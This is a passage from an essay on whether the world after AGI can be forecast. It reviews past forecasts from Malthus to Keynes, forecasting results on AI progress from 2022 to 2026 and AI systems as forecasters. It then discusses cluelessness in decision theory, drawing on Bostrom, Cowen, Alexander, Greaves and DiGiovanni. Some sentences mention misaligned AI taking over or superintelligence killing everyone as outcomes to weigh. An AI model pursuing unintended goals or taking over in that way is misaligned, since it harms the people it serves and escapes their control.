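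Luu seems closer to the truth about famous futurists, but neither he nor Karnofsky had a good sample for judging careful forecasters, because people get onto a list of well-known futurists, or sell science fiction, by being interesting. Karnofsky thought the comparison was unfair to present-day forecasts of AI, because people had put much more work into them.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an online post based on many old predictions, suggests that futurists did fairly well at saying what would become technically possible, and much better than educated opinion at the time, which nearly always underestimated it. But their dates were often too early, and they showed little ability to foresee how a technology would affect society. This is only one reader's impression, but Asimov's predictions fit it. He was right about the phones, but he also expected machines to do so much of the work by 2014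 that people would suffer badly from boredom.

### Malthus, Condorcet and Keynes

None of these forecasts covered a period with a change as large as AGI might bring. The nearest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, and the best-known forecast made near its start is by the economist Thomas Malthus.

In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount in each period. He put the population of Britain at seven million. After a century of unchecked growth there would be 112 million people, and food for only 35 million. He predicted that hunger, disease and other checks would keep the population from reaching 112 million, and would always keep most people poor.

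By 1901 Britain had about 37 million people, and average real wages had roughly doubled. The country imported much of its food and paid for it with earnings from industry. From the 1870s British couples also had fewer children as they grew richer, though Malthus's theory implied they would have more.

Malthus was replying in part to the Marquis de Condorcet, who had predicted in a sketch of human progress that science would let the same land feed many more people, and that couples would choose to limit their families before overpopulation became a problem. Condorcet was broadly right about population and food, but too hopeful about other things, including the end of war. He had made a good forecast across the break, but a reader in 1798 had no obvious way to know that, because most of the historical evidence supported Malthus.

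The economist John Maynard Keynes made his forecast well after the change. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. By the early 2020s, output per person in both Britain and the United States had risen by an amount within his range, even though he had wrongly assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population.

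Keynes also thought people might then work only fifteen hours a week, because they would have most of what they needed. Full-time workers in Britain still work about thirty-six. Hours fell for several decades, but people spent much of their new wealth on bigger houses, better medicine and foreign holidays. Keynes knew that some wants have no limit, such as the desire to be richer than the neighbours, but he underestimated how much they would matter. His growth forecast only required an old trend to continue, while his forecast about hours depended on what people would want once they were richer than anyone had been before.

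Keynes could use the growth rate because industrial growth had already lasted for more than a century. Malthus had no such figures. But even a long trend can mislead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output to a law of acceleration for technology and eventually for thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, as Adams reckoned it had in the nineteenth century, the world would have mined about 4,000 times as much in 2020 as in 1900. It mined about ten times as much. Keynes expected growth to continue at a moderate pace, whereas Adams expected it to keep accelerating. Adams was wrong even though there was no break in the trend like the one that made Malthus's forecast fail.

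### What would have to stay the same

The forecasts that did well all relied on something that lasted, and how far ahead they worked depended on how long it lasted. A player's habits in a gambling game last for a few minutes. North Korea's motives for wanting a bomb, and the engineering that made one slow to build, lasted for decades. Computing costs also kept falling for decades. Population forecasts do well over about twenty years because most of the people they count are already alive. Economic growth in rich countries has stayed within a fairly narrow range for much longer.

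Forecasts were generally more accurate on broad questions than on detailed ones, but breadth didn't guarantee accuracy. Malthus was wrong about whether ordinary people would be richer in a hundred years, and the border forecasts, which concerned whole countries, were much less accurate at twenty-five years than at ten.

Nobody in these studies had to forecast across a change in who does the thinking. In the Industrial Revolution, engines took over work that muscles had done, but people still made all the decisions. The scores therefore can't show how well forecasters would do after AGI. Malthus's failure is a warning, but it is a single case, and Condorcet foresaw more than Malthus did.

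A forecaster can still ask what each prediction depends on, and whether that would last if machines made most of the important decisions. The nuclear specialists relied partly on physics, which would last, and partly on the fears of human governments, which might not. Keynes's growth rate depended on how fast people could invent things and put them to use, which AGI would change. The trend in computing costs might continue or speed up, but its past regularity came from human engineers working for human customers.

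An official in 2026 who wants to forecast how many people will be over seventy in 2050 can start by counting everyone now over forty-six. She would usually then use death rates to estimate how many will survive, but those rates would be useless if AGI led to a cure for ageing or to a catastrophe. Without them she would have no lower limit, but the number still couldn't exceed the number of people now over forty-six.

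## Whether forecasts get worse as AI advances

If nobody can foresee the world after AGI, forecasting might get harder before AGI arrives. Forecasters' errors would grow as AI systems did more of the important work, or careful forecasters would start giving wider ranges. If prediction horizons shrink gradually as machines take over, this should already have begun, and forecasters have made enough dated predictions about AI since 2022 for a rough check. Even a clear result couldn't settle whether Vinge was right, because these predictions are about developments before AGI and his thesis is about the world after it.

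### Experts who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with later results on three tests of language models. The superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 per cent to the scores that AI systems reached, while the specialists had assigned 21, 25 and 44 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were more surprised despite their stronger general records.

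The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only fifteen problems, as a reader pointed out, so a few solutions were enough to make the forecast look five years off. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier systems had already solved three between them.

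A better test uses the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is how long a software task would take a skilled person if an AI system can complete it at a given success rate. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 per cent success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model from the AI company Anthropic was measured at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

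People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 of them, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a research engineering test and an advanced mathematics test. AI scored higher than they forecast at hacking (82 per cent against a forecast of 62) and using a computer (73 against 60), and lower at fixing software bugs (81 against 88).

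Their errors about the wider world were larger. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey caused part of the revenue error. The rest matters because most questions about life after AGI concern its effects on companies and voters, which these forecasters predicted much less accurately than test scores.

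### A scenario that was too fast and then too slow

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, isn't quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that the detail made it less likely to come true. But its overall timing matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

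AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation and its scores on fixing software bugs were behind. The writers also moved their own expected dates later during 2025.

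Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, METR published an investigation inside Anthropic, estimating that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most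 aggressive in the group. All the writers now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

These forecasters' predictions were too early at first and, after they corrected them, too late. That is more worrying than the panel's consistent underestimates, because a forecaster who always errs in one direction can adjust for it.

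But it isn't certain what they got wrong, because people disagree about what has happened. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion about the same autumn. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that AI systems reach an 80 per cent success rate only on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. On his figures, *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI systems can complete by more than a hundredfold, and the gap is growing.

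Naam and METR could both be right, because a researcher who gives AI many short tasks may work much faster even if no AI can complete a long one. Until companies publish more, readers will disagree about whether the scenario is five months slow or much too fast.

Small changes in assumptions also produce large changes in dates. When Kokotajlo revised his forecast in April, he shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated programmer would need from three years of work to one. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, the old assumptions require twelve doublings, which take five and a half years. The new ones require a little over ten, which take about three and a half years, so the date moves two years earlier. Kokotajlo's own dates were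 earlier because he expected the doublings to speed up. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust anyone's exact date, but it is an ordinary problem of extrapolation that demographers and engineers also face.

### The receding date on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked for years when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass several different tests. In early 2020 the combined forecast was about 2051. By July 2023 it was January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). That month passed and the question stayed open. The later dates in this table come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and from the site's list of questions in July 2026.

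| When users gave the forecast | Median date | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
| December 2024 | May 2027 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 |

For three years, Metaculus users have thought weakly general AI was between two and three years away. Their 2023 forecast was too early, although the rules may explain some of the delay, because the question can't resolve until one system has passed every test.

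The site also has a question about a stronger kind of general AI, which must pass a harder Turing test and have good robotic skills. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast date for this moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The forecast has barely changed since then, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The institute's experts give a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, although their definition doesn't require robots.

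The forecasters' ranges don't clearly show growing confusion either. In December 2024, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI ran from October 2025 to January 2031. Two months later, in another copy of the question, the range was a year wider. Two months is too short to show a trend, and the range could have widened because some users had stopped expecting weakly general AI within the year.

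### Whether the errors are growing

The best evidence that forecasting errors are growing comes from mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one when these forecasts were made. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one that year, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists among the field's failures. In November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. If the proof stands, the panel's forecast was too slow by many years.

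Others had expected the same thing to progress faster than it did. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did.

Some specialists interviewed for the Astral Codex Ten article doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem, because the surprises may share a single cause. Suppose someone gives each of twenty AI breakthroughs a 5 per cent chance. If the breakthroughs are independent, about one will happen. But if they all depend on whether AI research speeds up, there is a 95 per cent chance that none will happen and a 5 per cent chance that all will. If they all happen, the forecaster has made only one mistake, even though a critic might count twenty. This is a fair defence of a single bad year, but it is less convincing for forecasters who have underestimated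 test scores since 2022 and had time to learn from it.

The record of past forecasts doesn't show that errors are growing. People mostly remember the forecasts that failed badly, and nobody has asked comparable questions every year and scored all the answers. Still, the record shows that even specialists can't date advances in AI to within a few years. If AI is now speeding up research, then being wrong by the same number of months will also mean being wrong about more and more progress.

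### Forecasts of the world after AGI

These errors are in forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Far fewer people have tried to forecast what happens afterwards, and nobody can score those forecasts yet. The next best test is how widely they differ.

In 2022 AI Impacts asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. Metaculus users expected the first superintelligence only 42 months after weakly general AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent, but the average was 9 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures.

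Economic forecasts range even more widely. In Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, the economy is about 2.3 times as large in 2060 as in 2026 if output would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year. Economists who study "explosive" growth usually define it as at least 30 per cent a year, which would make the economy about 7,500 times as large over the same period. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes similar disagreement about whether automating AI research would transform the economy.

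The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large international group of experts, says that even in the years up to 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

The institute's panel also gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be about as large as that of electricity, 24 per cent that of agriculture, and 11 per cent that of the rise of human beings. That leaves 30 per cent for something smaller. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

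None of this shows that the future after AGI is unpredictable in principle. Unpredictability need not cause disagreement, since nobody can predict a fair coin toss but everyone agrees on the odds. People disagree most when each thinks they have evidence, and one of them may be right, as Condorcet was about population. If someone could find out which experts to trust, much of the panel's disagreement would disappear even though nothing in the world had changed.

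Some of the spread also comes from how people answer surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the median dates were 2047 and 2116. That 69-year gap comes from the researchers, so it isn't evidence of how predictable AI is.

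Disagreement doesn't refute the thesis either, because people with no basis for giving odds would still give them, and their numbers would probably vary widely. The only way to test the thesis is to see whether some forecasting method does better than guessing after AGI arrives.

### AI systems as forecasters

That method may well be an AI system. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals were still beating individual AI systems as of May. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test.

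On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes questions about oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

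The cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. ForecastBench has a similar limit. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that few of its questions have resolved, and that most of those that have are short-range questions about data series. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is correct.

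Astral Codex Ten adds that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. A government considering a limit on AI research needs conditional forecasts of what would happen with the limit and without it. Researchers at the institute are now testing AI systems on a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

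### Whether forecasters could keep up

*Telling the Future* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. If AI makes the world change faster, a forecaster with such help might keep up, since, as Soto argues, what matters is how fast she thinks compared with the world around her.

Better forecasting skill may not make up for faster change. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. If everything happened ten times faster, the superforecasters' 300 days would shrink to 30, half of what ordinary forecasters manage now. They would need a tenfold improvement to get back to 300 days, and each improvement is likely to be harder than the last.

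Speed also can't make up for missing data. AI forecasters do well partly because they can look up how often similar events happened before and base nearly every step of a forecast on that. Their developers improve them by hiding recent events from them and having them practise predicting those events. After AGI, the past may be a poor guide, and AI forecasters have already underestimated progress in AI, as human forecasters did.

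Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the startup FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7 per cent, with sensible reasons about the number of viruses and the cost of trials. Its answer included the caveat that halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on how well the system estimated the chance of that acceleration, which is what forecasters have been worst at predicting.

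*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system that would combine forecasts from people and machines, and lists "cognitive monoculture" among its risks. If most governments and investors relied on a few similar models, they would all make the same mistakes at once, and averaging their forecasts would no longer help.

Forecasting questions would at least resolve sooner in a faster world. If events came ten times as fast, twelve days would bring as many results as a four-month Metaculus Cup does now. An AI forecaster could learn from its mistakes faster too, provided the new world had stable patterns to learn. People could check its record within a fortnight, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning, but they would still have to wait years to check its forecasts of events years ahead.

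## Whether an unforeseeable future still gives reasons to act

If nobody can know anything about the world after AGI, people may have no reason to prepare for it, as Bostrom pointed out in his 1998 comment on Vinge. To make the singularity go well, people would need some idea of how their present actions would affect the world after it. Unpredictability in Bostrom's strong sense rules this out, so anyone who believes in it has no reason to try. Bostrom didn't believe the singularity was unpredictable in this sense, and mentioned the consequence to show how strong the claim is.

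Sandberg complained that many discussions of the singularity end as soon as somebody says that nobody can predict anything beyond it, much as a religious believer might end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made many people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who attempted an analysis, so he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

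The complaint that calling AGI a singularity ends inquiry doesn't show that the future after AGI can be predicted, because a true belief can also end an inquiry. Few people spend much time trying to predict a fair lottery, because they understand how it works and know that they can't. But someone who stops at the word "singularity" doesn't have that kind of understanding, and never finds out which questions about the world after AGI have answers.

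### Reasons that don't need a forecast

Bostrom's argument applies only to reasons that depend on what happens after the singularity. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040 and nobody can foresee anything after 2042. A government could still try to prevent a war over chip factories in 2038, or support people who lose their jobs in 2041, because the benefits would come before 2042.

It is less clear that the government would have a reason to keep its options open. Suppose an irreversible policy is equally likely to turn out very good, worth 100, or very bad, worth −100. Adopting it now is worth nothing on average. Waiting loses 10 in value but gives the government a chance *q* of learning how the policy would turn out. If it learns this, it can adopt the policy only if it is good, which is worth 50 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 50*q* − 10, and the government should wait if *q* is more than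 20 per cent. If Bostrom's Unpredictability is true, *q* is zero until the singularity has happened. Waiting then makes sense only if people will still be able to choose afterwards, which is itself a prediction about the later world.

Preventing extinction seems a safer aim, because survivors can decide later what else is worth doing. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 2039, deflecting it would save billions of living people, which is reason enough to do it without knowing anything about 2050. But if the danger is superintelligence itself, the government has to predict which precautions would make it less likely to kill everyone, and according to the thesis, nobody can.

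Someone might also doubt that the survivors' future would be good. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that if people know too little about whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities. In Tarsney's calculation, nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction came from the distant future, and a donor who doesn't know whether that future is worth having can't count that benefit.

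Bostrom's argument therefore works against someone who thinks nobody can know anything about the later world. It has much less force if some coarse predictions are possible, because even one can give a reason to act. A government that thinks a treaty would make a permanent dictatorship slightly less likely, and knows of no comparable reason against it, has a reason to sign even if it can't describe the world that would follow.

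### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen started from a similar premise and concluded that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes that would follow, and that nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term results of AI either. He responded to predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about AI because he thought destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue. He still supported research on alignment and had funded some.

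Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would hardly be reassuring.

Alexander couldn't find a good version of Cowen's argument, so he answered several possible ones. One was that inventions don't destroy humanity, since none of the hundred or so major ones since the start of farming has done so. Alexander claimed in reply that a human species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and that the new species then wiped out the old one. The risk from AI is about 0 per cent if judged by the inventions and about 100 per cent if judged by the species. His claim about the species is doubtful,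 since modern humans interbred with Neanderthals, but it is still unclear which set of cases to use.

Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander answered that possibilities aren't all equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than "the aliens have a religion that makes them give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years". Cowen might also have meant that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. In reply, Alexander recalled the doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. Alexander himself estimated a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he complained that Cowen had called this only a "distant possibility" without giving a number.

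Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He said that Alexander had not considered Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put odds on what will happen, and had ignored Cowen's critical point, that AI was coming anyway. Cowen argued that several institutions already had such systems, the public liked them, the US government wasn't going to ban them, and its restrictions on chips probably wouldn't hold China back for long. He also suggested that people might be unable to make AI safer until they had seen more of it. Alexander replied again, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, they were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood Cowen.

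Cowen's best argument is that AI is coming anyway, which isn't the fallacy Alexander described. Someone who has no idea whether a plane can land safely should normally stay at home. Cowen answers that nobody has that option with AI, because America's long period of safety and slow technical change is ending with or without it. People will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, and if they go ahead they may at least get something in return.

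But the starship is also coming regardless, and people would still have to decide whether to greet it, hide or prepare for an attack. Even if nobody can stop AI, governments and companies can influence how fast and how carefully it develops. Cowen's case against waiting relies on forecasts, for example that China would take the lead and that countries won't cooperate. He can make these forecasts without contradicting himself, because he accepts that people can predict the short term imperfectly. But his case also assumes that going ahead will turn out better in the long run than going more slowly, and radical agnosticism gives him no reason to think so.

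On a podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen later argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case, and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. He puts the burden of proof on people who worry about AI, whereas Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who described the prediction problem, put it on the people building it. Ignorance about the future isn't enough to decide who should bear that burden.

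### One half or one tenth

Alexander wrote that if you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should say there is a 50 per cent chance that they are. This rule has the same fault as the argument about a hundred possibilities. It also counts possibilities, and it gets a different answer because it counts only two.

Suppose two ministers know nothing about the world after AGI except that there might be a catastrophe. Anna lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Ben lists ten outcomes. One is a catastrophe. The other nine are the possible combinations of wealth and freedom, where people are richer, poorer or about as rich as now, and their governments are freer, less free or about as free as now. He gives each outcome a probability of 1/10, including the catastrophe.

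Suppose a precaution costs 20 and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100. Anna expects to lose 50 without the precaution, so she buys it. Ben expects to lose only 10, so he doesn't. They disagree even though they have the same information.

Listing the outcomes differently changes the probabilities. Someone who spread her probability evenly over nine kinds of catastrophe and one outcome in which none of them happened would put the chance of catastrophe at 9/10. If she instead spread it evenly over every number of survivors from zero to eight billion, she would think extinction almost impossible.

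The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives a simpler example. She is about to take a book from her shelf, and all you know is that its cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is 1/2 if the options are red and not red, but much lower if you list all the colours. There is no natural list of colours to settle the matter, since turquoise, for example, might count as blue, green, or a colour of its own.

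Complete ignorance therefore supports neither calm nor alarm. Anna might tell Ben that a catastrophe would be so terrible that even a 1/10 chance justifies the precaution. She may be right, but Ben could make the chance as small as he liked by adding more outcomes to his list. To answer him, she needs evidence that the chance isn't tiny, such as facts about how companies train AI and who controls it, and then she is no longer arguing from ignorance.

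### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Greaves thinks that people may sometimes treat possibilities as equally likely despite these paradoxes. If you know nothing about a coin except that somebody is about to toss it, 1/2 seems the only reasonable probability to give heads. She uses this idea to answer part of the old worry, called cluelessness, that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

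Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This delays the two of you, and everyone you later meet, by a few seconds. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay is very likely to change which sperm reaches the egg, so they will have different children, who will have different children in turn. These effects multiply, although some philosophers have suggested that an act's effects fade like ripples on a pond.

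The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel exactly. If your act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, that unit will almost certainly not decide whether your act was for the best.

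But the later effects do cancel in expectation. The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every way that could happen, there is an equally plausible way that leaving her at the kerb could lead to one. These possibilities therefore don't affect which act has the higher expected value, so you can decide by the good you can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it isn't a problem for anyone.

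Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect good long-run effects from an act, and other specific reasons to expect bad ones. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign health programmes might also make governments less likely to provide good health care themselves. Such effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and there is no agreed way to weigh the arguments. Giving each side a probability of 1/2 would be a mistake, because two inconclusive arguments needn't be equally strong.

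Research on making AI systems obey their owners has the same structure. It could prevent a disaster in which a system pursues unintended goals, but it could also produce the obedient machines that keep a dictator in power for ever in MacAskill's scenario. A donor can't treat these possibilities as cancelling out, the way she could with the stories about the old lady.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because anyone who thinks about a simple case for long enough may find specific reasons in it.

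Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the donor thinks the chance that the research will do good overall is between 40 and 70 per cent, and can't narrow it down further. If success is worth 100 and failure −100, the expected value of funding it is between −20 and 40. Doing nothing is worth 0, so funding is better than doing nothing under some of her probabilities and worse under others.

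The two options aren't tied, because if they were, a small bonus to one would make it better. If the value of funding the research rises by 1, the range becomes −19 to 41, and the donor still can't say which option is better.

The difference matters because one reply to Bostrom assumes that all options are equally good if the future is unknowable. On this reply, someone who is 90 per cent sure that the future after AGI is unknowable should still decide as if it were knowable. If an act would be worth 10 in a knowable future and 0 in an unknowable one, it is worth 1 overall. But its value in an unknowable future may not be exactly 0. If that value could be anything from −100 to 100, the act's overall value is between −89 and 91, and the extra 1 doesn't settle whether she should do it.

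Philosophers disagree about what someone with a range of probabilities may do. A liberal rule lets her choose any option unless another is better on all her probabilities, so the donor may fund the research or not. A restrictive rule forbids any option if another is better on even one of her probabilities, so whatever the donor does is wrong. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible, because this might explain why such choices make people so uncomfortable. But she points out that people face similar choices whenever they take a job or decide whether to have children, and most aren't especially bothered, so she is unsure how deep the problem is.

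### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Chinese alchemists who were looking for an elixir of life discovered gunpowder. They could hardly have put modern artillery on a list of possible results. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that unimagined outcomes like this make cluelessness much worse. He set out the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and summarised it in *Cluelessness* (2026):

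1. To prefer one act to another out of impartial concern for everyone, you must have reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you can't say which act your idealised self would favour.
3. Everyone understands the total consequences of every act that coarsely.
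4. So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

People understand the consequences only coarsely, partly because some outcomes haven't occurred to them and they describe others, such as "misaligned AI takes over", so vaguely that many different worlds would fit. DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't affect other kinds of reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

DiGiovanni thinks the unimagined outcomes don't cancel out the way the distant effects of helping the old lady might, because discovering a new consideration should change what people expect of those still undiscovered. The known considerations may also be a biased sample, since people are more likely to think of ideas that interest them.

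Some critics reply that people always have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers, rightly, that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason for choosing one thing rather than another. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Cluelessness* drew a different conclusion, that if no act can be justified, he might as well carry on as before. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.)

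Another objection is that people who refuse to rank their options can lose money for nothing. Suppose the donor has a ticket that pays for the research and gives her a pound. She can't rank it against a ticket for doing nothing, so she agrees to swap. She can't rank that against a ticket that only pays for the research either, so she swaps again and ends up with her original ticket minus the pound. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes she must judge each swap on its own. If she can take into account what she has already given up, she can refuse the second swap.

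Perhaps people's best guesses only have to be slightly better than chance. The twenty-five-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored were better than chance, but nobody can score a guess about all the consequences of an act for all time, so DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how much weight such guesses deserve. Critics object that people also have to guess in everyday life. He answers that people understand everyday decisions much better and have often succeeded in similar ones. This is a fair answer, but it leaves unclear how well someone must understand a decision to trust a guess about it.

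In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 essays, but the judges didn't award the top prize of up to $50,000 because none had changed their minds significantly. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the outcome is weak evidence that his argument is sound.

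Elliott Thornley won a smaller first prize for contending that the argument's assumptions contradict its conclusion. In his example, a donor can choose a safe project worth 1 or one of two risky projects, north and south. If the world turns out one way, north is worth 10 and south is worth −6. If it turns out the other way, the values are swapped. If she has no idea how the world will turn out, she can't rank north or south against the safe project. But if she tosses a coin to choose between north and south, her expected value is 2 either way. She should therefore prefer the coin toss to the safe project, so at least one impartial preference is justified.

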